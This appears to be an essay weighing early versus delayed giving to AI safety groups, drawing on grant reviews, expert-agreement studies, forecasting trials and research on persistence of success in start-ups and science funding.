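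Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, agreed with GiveWell to announce its grants before most individuals gave, rather than wait until the end of the year and fill whatever funding gaps remained. That way, individuals would have no reason to wait for it. A donor planning to give $1 million disagreed with GiveWell about how much a charity called SCI should raise. GiveWell set a target of $6.8 million, halfway between the totals that would have resulted if either side had kept its plans secret.

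In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), Ali, an economist, defended having a large funder announce its fair share first. Individual donors can then respond to a known plan, which works better than everyone guessing at the same time.

The same remedies would work for donors A and B. If A announces a gift to the young group, B can safely choose the fallback, and their gifts do 10.7 units of good in total. If they split that gift equally and put the rest of this year's money into the fallback, each does 5.35 units of good, more than the 5.1 they expect when they guess. Splitting the gift works only if the two halves together are enough to keep the group open.

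Donors may also differ in how much they give up by going first. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) studied two players with different safe options. They found that the player with the better safe option experiments less when the options differ enough for each player to follow a simple stopping rule. A donor who knows an excellent established group that needs money therefore has less reason to make an exploratory gift. An AI company executive whose money METR won't accept may have a worse alternative, and so give up less by going first.

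### Where next year's knowledge comes from

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought the main reason to give later was to learn more first. In *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*, Stafforini's interview with him when he was a graduate student, Christiano said he would not be surprised if his best-guess charity in ten years was several times better than his current one. But he thought most of the learning came from research comparing causes and from exploratory giving, so funding more of that work could be better than either waiting or giving to the charity that currently seemed best. He had little interest in expanding global health programs that already worked.

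Christiano also wrote in 2013 that if everyone stopped giving, they would mostly stop learning, although a small share of the giving produced much of what they learned. A donor who waits benefits from other people's work. His argument supports making exploratory gifts now and delaying gifts that teach donors little, such as another year's funding for a well-understood fallback. He was mainly comparing whole causes, however, and saw little urgency at the time. A donor who thinks AI safety work is urgent would lose more by delaying the fallback gift.

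The same question came up in a 2025 online discussion of whether AI company employees should sell shares to give sooner. One commenter expected donors to be wiser in a year and to regret some gifts made now, but didn't think this outweighed the reasons to give early. Another replied that donors would be wiser mainly because of what people did during that year, and that more spending would let people do and learn more. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* also counts information and practice among the benefits of giving now.

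The reply is right about donors as a group but often wrong about a single small donor. The 2026 estimates in Manifund's funder bulletin add up to about $1.85 billion, with some money counted twice. A donor who holds back $100,000 reduces that total by about 1/18,500, and will learn almost as much by next year as if they had given it.

Some of this money is meant for new projects. Manifund reports that about 40 people can approve quick "Speculation Grants" for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the program began. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began making grants this year, gives quickly to new projects and individuals and expects to distribute $11 million.

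The reply does hold, however, for a project that no one will fund. In late 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* suggested that small donors act as "angel donors", finding groups too small or new for Coefficient Giving to notice and passing them on. Project Tailwind's grants start at $200,000, so a team that needs $60,000 for a first test may still need another funder.

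*We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post by someone who works on AI safety policy and field-building, lists other gaps. It argues that large funders are reasonably good at giving second and third checks to proven organizations but struggle to judge newer ones, and that they avoid public movement-building and groups representing workers or religious communities. The author is less sure about what existing funders do than about the case for giving early, but some of the gaps have clear causes, such as tax rules that limit lobbying by ordinary charities.

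A lack of other funding is also a warning, because other donors may have looked at the group and found it weak. The donor should ask the group where it applied and why it was turned down. If funders said the grant was too small, or that they couldn't pay for lobbying, the donor learns little about the team's quality. If three funders read the group's work and thought the method was wrong, the donor should consider the group less likely to be strong.

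Some groups that appear to have backers may not get funded. Manifund quotes the organizer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants as saying that problems in this year's round delayed decisions and stopped some grants that evaluators had recommended. A donor who assumes that a promising group will get funding elsewhere could check with the group first.

### Publishing results and reasons

Other donors learn from an early gift only if they can see what happened. In the example, the young group's record is worth 0.6 units to one donor making another gift next year, and 6 units in total to ten such donors. A donor who never plans to give again has no use for the record, so its value then depends entirely on sharing it. Christiano told Stafforini that donors should aim to learn in a way that also helps other people decide.

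Much of what AI safety funders learn is hard for others to use. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a 2026 post by the developers of a public funding database, says that every funder rebuilds the same map of the field and every applicant repeats the same pitch. As of November 1, according to Manifund, Coefficient's public database still omitted its grant to Resolution, and the OpenAI Foundation hadn't published a list of the AI safety and resilience grants it had described in June. Manifund makes its own grants public, so other donors can at least see which projects it backed.

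Publishing results could also make some donors less willing to go first. Renault and colleagues compared games in which everyone sees the outcome of each experiment with games in which players see only whether others keep experimenting. Players experimented at least as much when outcomes were private as when they were public. If one player continues, the other suspects a success and becomes more optimistic, so a player whose experiment failed may even continue in order to encourage the other. In equilibria without random choices, players ran between one and two times the ideal number of experiments. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015) found that when outcomes are public, free-riding persists even if players can coordinate through a mediator, but that privacy combined with simple messages can sometimes restore the ideal amount of experimentation.

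A donor who hides failures to keep others giving would be exploiting those donors, who would go on funding weak groups. The results suggest that publishing outcomes won't by itself persuade anyone to pay for the first experiment. Donors still have to agree on who goes first or share the cost. *We need unhobbled donors* proposes that large funders refund the early backers of projects they later expand, which is close to retroactive funding.

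The donor's reasons are worth publishing along with the results. If other donors see only the gift, they learn only that someone thought the group was good enough. If nine people copy it, the group has ten supporters, but only one of them has examined its work. If the first donor explains that they worked with the founders for two years but know nothing about the group's finances, the next donor can check the finances instead of copying the gift.

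Donors can also help by writing down, before they give, how likely the group seems to succeed and what result would change their minds. If the group then fails, other donors can learn from a short public account whether the idea was wrong or the team ran out of money, and avoid paying for the same experiment again.

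## How well AI safety projects can be judged before and after funding

Waiting for a track record pays only if donors judge groups clearly better after seeing results than before. Suppose a donor is choosing between two young groups, one that would use the money well and one that would waste it. The donor would pick the right group 60% of the time today and 75% of the time after seeing a year of results. Waiting is then worthwhile if the delay destroys less than a fifth of the gift's value. If p is the chance of choosing correctly now and q is the chance of choosing correctly later:

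Break-even loss from delay = 1 − p/q

If the donor could already choose correctly 70% of the time, the break-even loss would be less than 7%.

Researchers have measured how much experts agree about proposals, and one reviewer checked what a set of old grants had produced, but the available evidence on AI safety doesn't measure p or q directly.

### What experts can tell from a proposal

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to test whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals, so they first had to find out how far human experts agree. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested questions that might have led to those proposals, and the team added some of its own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals to answer 45 of the questions.

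Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who hadn't heard the discussion. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

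Agreement and accuracy are different things. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, two researchers each pick it with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then:

Chance that they agree = p² + (1 − p)²

By this formula, 53% agreement means that each researcher picks the better proposal about 62% of the time, which is poor but not useless. The true figure could be lower, because researchers who share a mistaken belief, such as too much faith in a fashionable method, will agree on the worse proposal.

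Discussion by itself didn't help, as agreement afterwards was 49% across all the judgements. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in only 65 of the 353 comparisons. In those cases it was 68%, which means each researcher was right about 80% of the time if both were equally accurate. Agreement rose to 83% when the confident researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, but fewer than 20 pairs of proposals answering the same question met both conditions.

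The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in that judgement. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these judgements 77% of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team compared scores from different people. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The team kept only pairs in which somebody saw a clear difference, so neither figure measures how well experts choose grants in general.

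A donor who asks a specialist to compare two groups should therefore ask how sure the specialist is. If the specialist is confident and right 80% of the time, even perfect information a year later would justify waiting only if the delay reduced the gift's value by less than 20%. If the specialist can't tell the groups apart, and so has a 50% chance of picking the better one, waiting for results that let the donor choose correctly 75% of the time would be justified even if the delay reduced the gift's value by up to a third.

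The reasons for disagreement also matter, because a year of results would settle only some of them. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
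| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work accounted for about a third of the disagreements. A donor can deal with those without waiting, by rereading the proposal or asking the applicants what they meant. Experiments could settle the 23% that came from different expectations about facts, but not whether a novel project is worth more than a tractable one. So only about a quarter of the disagreements were clearly the kind a track record could resolve.

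The researchers had less time and information than a donor usually does. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal, as one reader pointed out in the online discussion of *TASTE*. The proposals had no authors, so nobody could ask whether the team was able to do the work. The same AI model wrote all of them, with short empirical projects as its examples, so they probably differed less than real applications do. A grantmaker who spends a week on an application and interviews the founders should do better than 62%. But nobody carried out the projects, so the study can't show whether the proposals that experts preferred would have produced better research.

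### AI models as judges and forecasters

A donor with no specialist to ask might turn to an AI model. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the weakest scored about 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. Baig's team also had ties to Anthropic. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability evidently didn't carry over to this task.

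A donor could reduce some of the models' errors. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the models' estimates moved by up to 25 percentage points, so a donor should ask twice, reversing the order the second time. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, and much worse on the 18 pairs that answered the same one. When the team hid the question, the models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. If a donor gives a model a list of funding priorities along with the applications, the model may rank applicants by how closely they echoed the list.

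Examples of the researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A donor who shows a model their own past grants could get judgments that repeat their own habits.

The test somewhat favored the researchers, who could talk to each other before settling on their preferences, while each model worked alone. One author conceded online that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion.

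Forecasts are another way to judge a project in advance. FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, tried this in August 2026 on 18 AI safety funding proposals. An employee published the results, and the company gains if donors find them useful. For each proposal, the tool estimated the chance of success if the donor gave none, part or all of the amount requested. It ran an average of 78 searches and read an average of 39 pages per proposal.

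FutureSearch counted a project as successful if a named outsider took an action that relied on the project's new work by the end of 2028. The action had to be on the public record and take money, effort or risk on the outsider's part. For the campaign group ControlAI, that meant a sitting member of a parliament signing a public campaign statement. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, it meant a leading AI company or a government institute documenting its use of those tools in an official evaluation. Academic citations and social media attention didn't count.

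The comparison between funding levels is the most useful part of the method, because a project can be likely to succeed without the donor. One proposal was to support journalism, and success meant citations in two official government proceedings. The tool estimated the chance of success at 78% if the donor gave nothing, 79% with a gift of $50,000 and 81% with $171,000. By those estimates, the full amount would raise the chance by three percentage points. If the citations appear in 2028, the project would probably have succeeded without the gift, though the donor will be tempted to credit it. A track record doesn't show what a group would have done without a particular donor's money.

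The forecasts have several weaknesses. In the first scenario the donor gives nothing but others may still give, so a small difference might mean only that the project has other backers. A three-point difference could also be smaller than the tool's error, and many of the forecasts can't be scored until the end of 2028. FutureSearch didn't contact the applicants, and it left out projects that didn't suit its measure, including Mox, a community space, and Doom Debates, which tries to raise awareness of AI risk. It also warned that the tool gives too little weight to red flags that hardly affect the chance of success. A group with careless bookkeeping, for example, might still get its tools into an official evaluation.

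### What 23 old grants produced

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviews how grantees did after they were funded. It covers the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported small and new projects until it closed this August. By the time of the review, every grantee had had at least two years to produce something.

| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
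|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | |

Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. For each remaining grantee, Sempere searched Google and two online forums but contacted few people, aiming to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time.

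Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. Sempere nevertheless wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate" and found it intuitively disappointing. That range is closer to the successful grants' share of the money, about 41%. Missing information creates much more uncertainty than the gap between those figures. Six of the 23 grants had very little information, so the success rate could be from 48%, if all six failed, to 74%, if all six succeeded. Including the five excluded grants widens the range to 39–79%.

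A low success rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. In the earlier example, the young group was the better choice despite a 70% chance of achieving nothing, and Sempere thought the fund's rate might mean it was taking the right amount of risk. To check, a donor would need to know how much good the successes did. Sempere's categories don't measure that, so they wouldn't show whether one of the six best grants did more good than all the others combined.

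The categories also depend on expectations, because Sempere judged each grant by whether it achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable. A modest project that went to plan could therefore get a better rating than an ambitious one that fell slightly short. The fund had published its reasons for the grants, sometimes at length, but reasons are harder to check than forecasts. If its managers had recorded probabilities for particular results, as FutureSearch has now done for 18 proposals, a later reviewer could have tested their judgement.

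Sempere found that grantees with experience in the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. If that holds generally, donors can get some of the benefit of a track record without waiting. A one-year-old group may have published nothing, but its founders may have published similar experiments while at a university or an AI company, and donors can read those papers now. Sempere suggested that people might do the work for free first and get paid later, but noted drawbacks. For example, this favors people who can afford to work unpaid.

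The finding could be partly an illusion. People with more experience usually leave more traces online, so a quick search is more likely to turn up their successes. The same person also judged both the experience and the outcome. Sempere recognized a similar problem with another pattern, that researchers with a well-defined plan seemed to do better. A plan may look vaguer after the project fails than it did at the time.

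Sempere assessed every grant but kept most of the assessments private, because a mistaken public judgement could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. One reader of the private version found few surprises. People and groups that had already done valuable work went on to do more, and those that hadn't did less well. That reader thought anyone who followed the field's online forums closely could have guessed much the same. Two years of results would have changed few decisions for a donor that well informed, but most donors know much less and would have learned more.

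### Why records mislead or stay blank

Sempere couldn't rate six of the 23 grants because there was too little public information about them. These grants were larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the others. Sempere first took the lack of information as a sign of failure, but after following up on some grants, found that a few had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess.

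Waiting for a track record is worth less when the record may turn out blank. In the earlier example, a year's record was worth 0.775 units of good. If 26% of young groups leave no readable record, and strong and weak groups are equally likely to do so, that value falls to about 0.57. A donor who sees a blank record has learned nothing about whether the group is strong, and should still fund it because its expected 3 units exceed the fallback's 2.5. A donor who treats the blank record as a failure and chooses the fallback loses half a unit of expected good each time.

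A blank record counts against a group only if weak groups are more likely than strong ones to have one, but even a small difference can matter. If weak groups are 1.3 times as likely to have a blank record, the chance that a group with one is strong falls from 30% to about 25%, and the donor's fallback becomes as good as funding the group. The donor can often avoid guessing by asking the group what it has done.

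Judging a group by its public record may not work when its results are confidential. Suppose a group persuades officials to drop a dangerous exemption from a draft law, after promising not to discuss the conversations. The group can't publish its best result, and FutureSearch's measure, which requires a public record, would miss it too. But a weak group can also claim influence it isn't free to describe. A large funder can ask the officials in private, while a donor with $100,000 may not know whom to call. Waiting doesn't help that donor much, because the evidence will still be confidential next year.

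Other results are public but arrive late. Sempere looked at grants after at least two years, and FutureSearch gave its 18 projects 29 months. In the original example, a donor who waited one year broke even if the delay reduced the gift's value by about 20%. If the same record takes two years to appear, the break-even loss falls to about 11% a year, and the young group has to survive twice as long without the gift.

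Some of the most important results may arrive too late to help any donor choose. Baig and colleagues point out that research on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals often depends on forecasts about future systems, which nobody can yet check. A group might build an excellent record by showing that its method makes today's models safer, publishing the result and winning the respect of other researchers, but the method could still fail on a more capable model.

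Donors are tempted to rely on results that are easy to count. Robert Miles got $39,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund to explain AI safety on YouTube. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year, and rated the project more successful than expected. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the views weren't due to the grant alone, but Sempere thought that even 30 cents a view would be cheap.

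The grant probably did go well, but view counts don't measure the good the fund wanted to do. Sempere wrote that the project's value depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors or change society more broadly, which was still uncertain and hard to measure. The videos would be an extraordinary bargain if one viewer in 100,000 became a productive safety researcher, but a million views might have achieved little if none did.

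Citation counts are also hard to interpret. *TastyBench* (2025) tested whether AI models could predict how quickly papers would gather citations, to measure whether they could recognize good research. The models did badly, but the paper also suggested that citations may be a flawed measure. A paper can attract citations because its topic is fashionable or its code is convenient, and a useful report written for one regulator may attract none.

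Rewarding groups for the number of papers they publish can also encourage weak groups to publish many small ones. Suppose this raises the share of weak groups with good records from 30% to 50%, while 80% of strong groups still have good records. The value of the record then falls from 0.775 units to 0.425. A less obvious test, such as whether a safety team at an AI company still uses the group's software after six months, is harder to fake but takes donors more work to check.

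### Comparing organizations from the outside

Manifund's *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* (2025) describes an attempt to find the most cost-effective AI safety groups, much as GiveWell does for global health charities. Its author spent about 20 hours on the project and expected that 100 hours would have led to quite different conclusions. The author narrowed a list of more than 50 organizations to 13 non-profits that were trying to make highly advanced AI systems safe. Six of these were publicly asking for donations, but the author couldn't rank them with any confidence.

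More time would have helped, but the post also mentions long feedback loops and the risk that a project does serious harm. Much of the information a donor needs wasn't public. Often the donor could see only a group's own appeal, and sometimes that other funders hadn't supported it. The author couldn't tell why Coefficient Giving had funded Timaeus but not the other groups on the list, or whether those groups had even applied. Manifund didn't have the staff to evaluate every organization itself.

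The post proposed that Manifund collect short reactions from experts, anonymously if necessary, such as "Right idea, wrong team." These would help donors tell whether a weak track record is due to the idea or the team, which the record alone doesn't show. More funding won't fix a wrong idea, but if only the team is wrong, the donor can look for another group working on the same idea. The reactions would still be opinions, though, and *TASTE* found that researchers agreed no more often than chance when they weren't confident.

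Donors also disagree about what counts as success. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* separates "guarding" (making sure that companies develop and release AI models only when it is safe) from "robustness" (making the models themselves safer). A donor who thinks outside rules will push companies to solve the technical problems may prefer to fund guarding, while one who expects those rules to fail against very advanced models, or to disappear after an election, may prefer robustness. If a group spends three years getting a testing requirement into law, the first donor will see a major success and the second will see little of value. Another year of results would not resolve their disagreement, because both have read the track record correctly.

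The same result can count for or against a group. One reaction the post suggested was that a project speeds up AI capabilities at least as much as it helps safety. A widely used technique for controlling AI models might prevent accidents, but it might also make the models easier to sell and so speed up the development of more dangerous ones. A donor who counts only how many companies adopted the technique can't tell which effect was larger.

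The longest-running public attempt to compare these organizations by their results was by a pseudonymous writer called Larks, who reviewed the field's research every year from 2016 to 2021 to decide where to donate. Larks compared what each organization had produced with what it had spent. Larks acknowledged that this method favors mature organizations over new ones, whose value lies mostly in the future, but thought it was right for donors without close ties to the groups. On that view, people who know the founders well should fund the early years, and donors who know less should take over once there are results an outsider can check.

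Having well-informed donors fund new groups early while others wait for results fits the evidence better than a single rule for every donor. Someone who has worked with the founders can judge their earlier work now, and experience was the best sign of later success that Sempere found. An outsider with ten minutes per proposal is close to guessing and can learn more from results, if the group produces something public within a year or two. But this arrangement depends on enough well-informed people having money to give.

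## Whether early results predict later ones in science and start-ups

A donor who waits a year and then funds the group with the best results assumes that those results will continue. AI safety has too few finished projects to show how often that assumption is correct, but science and venture capital (investment in young companies in return for a share of them) have thousands of cases. In both fields, success tends to repeat, though much less than a ranking by past results would suggest. Some of the repetition occurs because early success attracts money and attention.

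### Founders who succeed once

Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, studied 8,753 founders of 3,796 venture-backed companies, 708 of whom had founded more than one. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public or filed to do so by the end of 2007. After adjusting for industry, year, location, the company's stage and its investors' experience, they predicted these success rates:

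| Founder's history | Chance that the new company succeeds |
|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 30.3% |
| Failed before | 21.8% |
| First-time founder | 20.9% |

*Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Lerner 2010), a summary by one of the four authors, gives success rates of 20% for founders who had failed before and 18% for first-time founders. In both versions, having started a company before made little difference unless that company had succeeded.

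In the donor's example, these figures make the case for waiting look weak. Suppose a success does 10 units of good, a failure does none and the fallback does 2.5. About 37% of the repeat founders had succeeded the first time, so a repeat founder whose history is unknown has a 24.9% chance of success, or 2.49 expected units. The donor is therefore almost indifferent between the founder and the fallback, which is when a record is most valuable. Even so, seeing the record raises the expected good only from 2.5 units to 2.69, so the donor should wait only if the delay destroys less than about 7% of the gift's value. These founders took more than five years on average to start their second company.

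An AI safety group's second year probably resembles its first more closely than a founder's second company resembles the first, so the group's record may predict its later results better than a founder's record does. The sample also leaves out founders who failed and then couldn't persuade investors to back them again. They would probably have done worse than those who could, so the true gap between successful and failed founders is probably wider.

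Timing explained part of the success. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Gompers and colleagues argue that timing is itself a skill, because founders who chose a good industry and year once tended to do so again. But that tendency was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for the industry and year of the new company. They also think a successful founder finds it easier to attract engineers and customers, which would give even a founder who succeeded by luck an advantage in the next company.

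The investors' experience mattered most when the founder had no earlier successes. First-time founders succeeded 20.9% of the time with more experienced investors and 14.3% with less experienced ones. For founders who had already succeeded, the figures were 32.2% and 31.6%. We can't tell from the data whether the experienced investors chose better or helped more. Either way, a donor gains more from a good specialist when funding a young group than when funding one with an excellent record.

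### Investors with early successes

Donors who delegate to grantmakers face the same question, since they may choose a fund because its early grants went well. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018 working paper, published in a finance journal in 2020) examined 895 American venture capital firms and 46,013 of their investments. For each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments, the share of its later investments that went public rose by about 1.5 percentage points, an increase of about 8% over the average share of 19%.

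A firm with four early successes out of ten should therefore have a success rate on later investments about three percentage points higher than a firm with two, although their early rates differed by 20 points. Comparing only investments made in the same year, state, industry and stage of company cuts the advantage roughly in half. The advantage had faded away by about the 60th company a firm invested in.

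To find out whether the successful firms were better at picking companies, Nanda and colleagues looked at how other firms' investments had done in the same industries, states and years as each firm's early investments. Those results predicted the firm's later success about as well as its own early results did, which suggests that early winners had mostly benefited from investing where and when companies were doing well. When they moved into new areas, they chose companies no better than other firms did.

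Early success led firms to join larger groups of investors and to buy into companies later, when it was easier to see which ones were doing well. These changes accounted for 57% to 74% of the advantage that remained among similar investments. Early success plausibly gave firms better access to deals, but this is an inference, because the data don't show which deals a firm wanted but couldn't get.

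Reputation probably helps a grantmaker less, because most charities accept money from anyone, though a well-known fund may still receive better applications. If three of a fund's first ten grants went to groups that are now famous, a donor should ask whether everyone funding that kind of work that year did equally well.

### When a scientist's best work appears

In science, a career's most cited work can come at any point. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that every work in a career was equally likely to have the greatest impact, as earlier research had found for scientists and artists. If the same holds for a group that will publish 20 papers, there is a 10% chance that its best paper is among the first two, so a donor who waits for two papers will usually decide before seeing it.

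Careers still differ in their overall level. Sinatra and colleagues, whose 2016 analysis of citations *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) discusses, explained this with a model in which the impact of each work is the product of two numbers:

Impact of a work = Q × p

Q belongs to the person and stays the same throughout a career, while p is luck, drawn afresh for each work. *Author Impact* (2020), a review of ways to measure and predict researchers' influence, gives the formula for estimating Q from citations:

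Q = exp(average of log citations − average of log p)

Averaging logarithms keeps one famous paper from dominating the estimate. If a researcher's three papers have 10, 10 and 640 citations, their ordinary average is 220, but the formula treats them like three papers with 40 citations each. According to the same review, Sinatra and colleagues found that Q predicts a scientist's future impact.

A year's work gives only a rough estimate of Q. For n papers, the earlier formula for how much weight to give an estimate becomes, on a logarithmic scale:

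Weight on the record = n / (n + (spread of luck / spread of Q)²)

If luck varies twice as much as Q, one paper gets a weight of 0.2, four papers get 0.5 and 16 papers get 0.8. A donor can therefore learn little from a young group's only paper, even if it is excellent, and may have to wait several years for a reliable estimate.

Researchers disagree about how much of Q is ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* starts from the estimate that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists, so papers that are already cited gain more citations. The simplest version of this model can't explain why some scientists consistently write highly cited papers, but the article argues that an improved version can. If it is right, even a long run of highly cited papers could depend heavily on early luck.

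Q may not be constant either. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that a fixed Q captures differences between people well but not how one person's impact changes over a career. A donor who funds a group during a hot streak may be funding work it will do after the streak ends.

### What reviewers add to a past record

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, asks panels of scientists to score applications and funds them mostly in order of score. Among 137,215 grants that it funded from 1980 to 2008, better-scored projects went on to produce more papers and citations. Part of the link could exist because panels favor applicants with impressive records, so the useful comparison is between applicants with similar pasts. The table shows how much less a grant produced if its score was one standard deviation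 worse, or about ten percentile points:

| Grants compared | Fewer citations | Fewer papers |
|---|---|---|
| All funded grants | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| Same field and year | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| Also similar past publications | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| Also similar careers, past grants, institutions and demographics | 14.8% | 7.3% |

Within a field and year, past publications account for about a fifth of the link between the panels' scores and citations. Most of the rest comes from information the panels found in the application itself. The panels were also better at spotting exceptional work than average work. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%.

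For any single grant, however, the score predicts output very poorly. Among grants with scores in the top 20 percentiles, scores explained less than 1% of the variation in output, a correlation of about 0.09. Restricting the comparison to applications that scored well lowers the correlation, and nobody can see what the rejected projects would have produced with the money. But donors also have to choose among several good applicants, so the low correlation within this group is still relevant to them.

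These reviewers had more information than most donors do. For most of the period, an NIH application ran to 25 pages, and the panels could also look up the applicant's past papers. Their success suggests that a donor can learn something from a detailed plan before any results exist, but not that a quick reading would be enough.

### Comparing applicants just above and below a funding line

An organization's record depends partly on how much money it has had. Comparing funded with unfunded applicants can't show how much the money mattered, because funders try to choose people who would have done well anyway. Researchers therefore use a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above the funding cutoff with those just below it.

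Reviewers rank the applicants, and the funder pays those above a line. Someone just above it is probably no better than someone just below, since reviewers can't measure quality that precisely, but only one of them gets the grant. If later outcomes rise gradually with rank and then jump at the line, the grant is the likely cause of the jump:

Effect of the grant = average outcome just above the line − average outcome just below it

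When a funder sometimes makes exceptions, researchers use a "fuzzy" version, dividing this difference by the jump in the chance of being funded. If crossing the line raises that chance by 80 percentage points and the number of later papers by four, the grant adds five papers. Both versions fail if applicants can manipulate their scores to land just above the line, and neither measures the grant's effect on applicants far from it.

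*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants who narrowly won a €250,000 Dutch grant for recent PhDs with applicants who narrowly missed it. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of people who have already succeeded to receive more rewards. Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who narrowly missed. After eight years, the narrow winners had raised about €180,000 more, not counting the first grant, and they were more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%).

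Bol and colleagues found that the winners hadn't produced measurably better research, with no jump at the funding line in publications, citations or the h-index, a measure that combines the two. Some of the difference arose because only 40% of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. But winners who applied also succeeded more often, about 44% of the time against 25%. Reviewers may have treated the first grant as a sign of quality, or the winners may have used the time it paid for to write better applications.

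British data on early-career medical grants suggest the same conclusion. According to *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, winners later raised more research income but overall did no better on other academic measures. Among women, however, winners gained more citations and influence in their fields than non-winners.

Newer and broader data suggest a smaller effect than the Dutch data. Across 14 programs run by six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom, 26% of people who had won an early-career grant later won another from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who hadn't. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap of about three percentage points before rounding, with roughly a 9% probability that the early grant didn't help at all. About a quarter of the overall gap therefore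 came from the grant itself, and the rest from existing differences between applicants. Winners were again more likely to reapply, but their later applications didn't reliably get better review scores.

A donor should therefore discount "has raised $2 million" as evidence of quality but not ignore it. Published research is safer evidence, because the Dutch and British grants did little to increase how much their winners published. This may not be true of young AI safety groups. An academic who misses a grant often still has a university salary and colleagues, while a new non-profit that misses one may have no full-time staff.

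Too few AI safety groups fall close to the funding line to run this test in the field yet. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the Dutch one, a study would need about 90 groups on each side of the line. To detect a gap between 20% and 18%, it would need about 6,000 on each side. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made 115 grants in its main round this year, and only some of those could have been close calls.

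### Near misses who did better

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant, worth $1.3 million on average over five years, with 623 who narrowly missed one. The two groups had similar records beforehand and published about as many papers afterwards. But over the next five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

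These figures cover only scientists who kept applying to the NIH or receiving its grants. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system within ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. If weaker scientists were more likely to leave, those who stayed would look better even if rejection had improved nobody. For example, if 50 of 100 winners are strong scientists and all 100 stay, half of those remaining are strong. If 50 of 100 near misses are also strong, but only 40 strong and 20 weak scientists stay, two-thirds of those remaining are strong.

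Wang and colleagues tried to rule out this selection effect by removing winners with few highly cited papers until the same share of each group remained. The near-miss group still did better, so they concluded that failure had probably taught people something or made them work harder. Data from six other funders cast doubt on that conclusion. Among people who reapplied after five years, those who had narrowly missed funding were again more highly cited. But the difference disappeared when all the original applicants were compared, and it did not appear for any funder among people who reapplied after ten years. NIH applicants may have reacted differently from applicants to these six funders, but selection is a simpler explanation.

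For a donor choosing among groups that still exist, the pattern matters more than its cause. If two groups had equally promising plans and now have equally good papers, the one that spent less money is probably stronger. That doesn't justify rejecting a young group in the hope that rejection will make it stronger.

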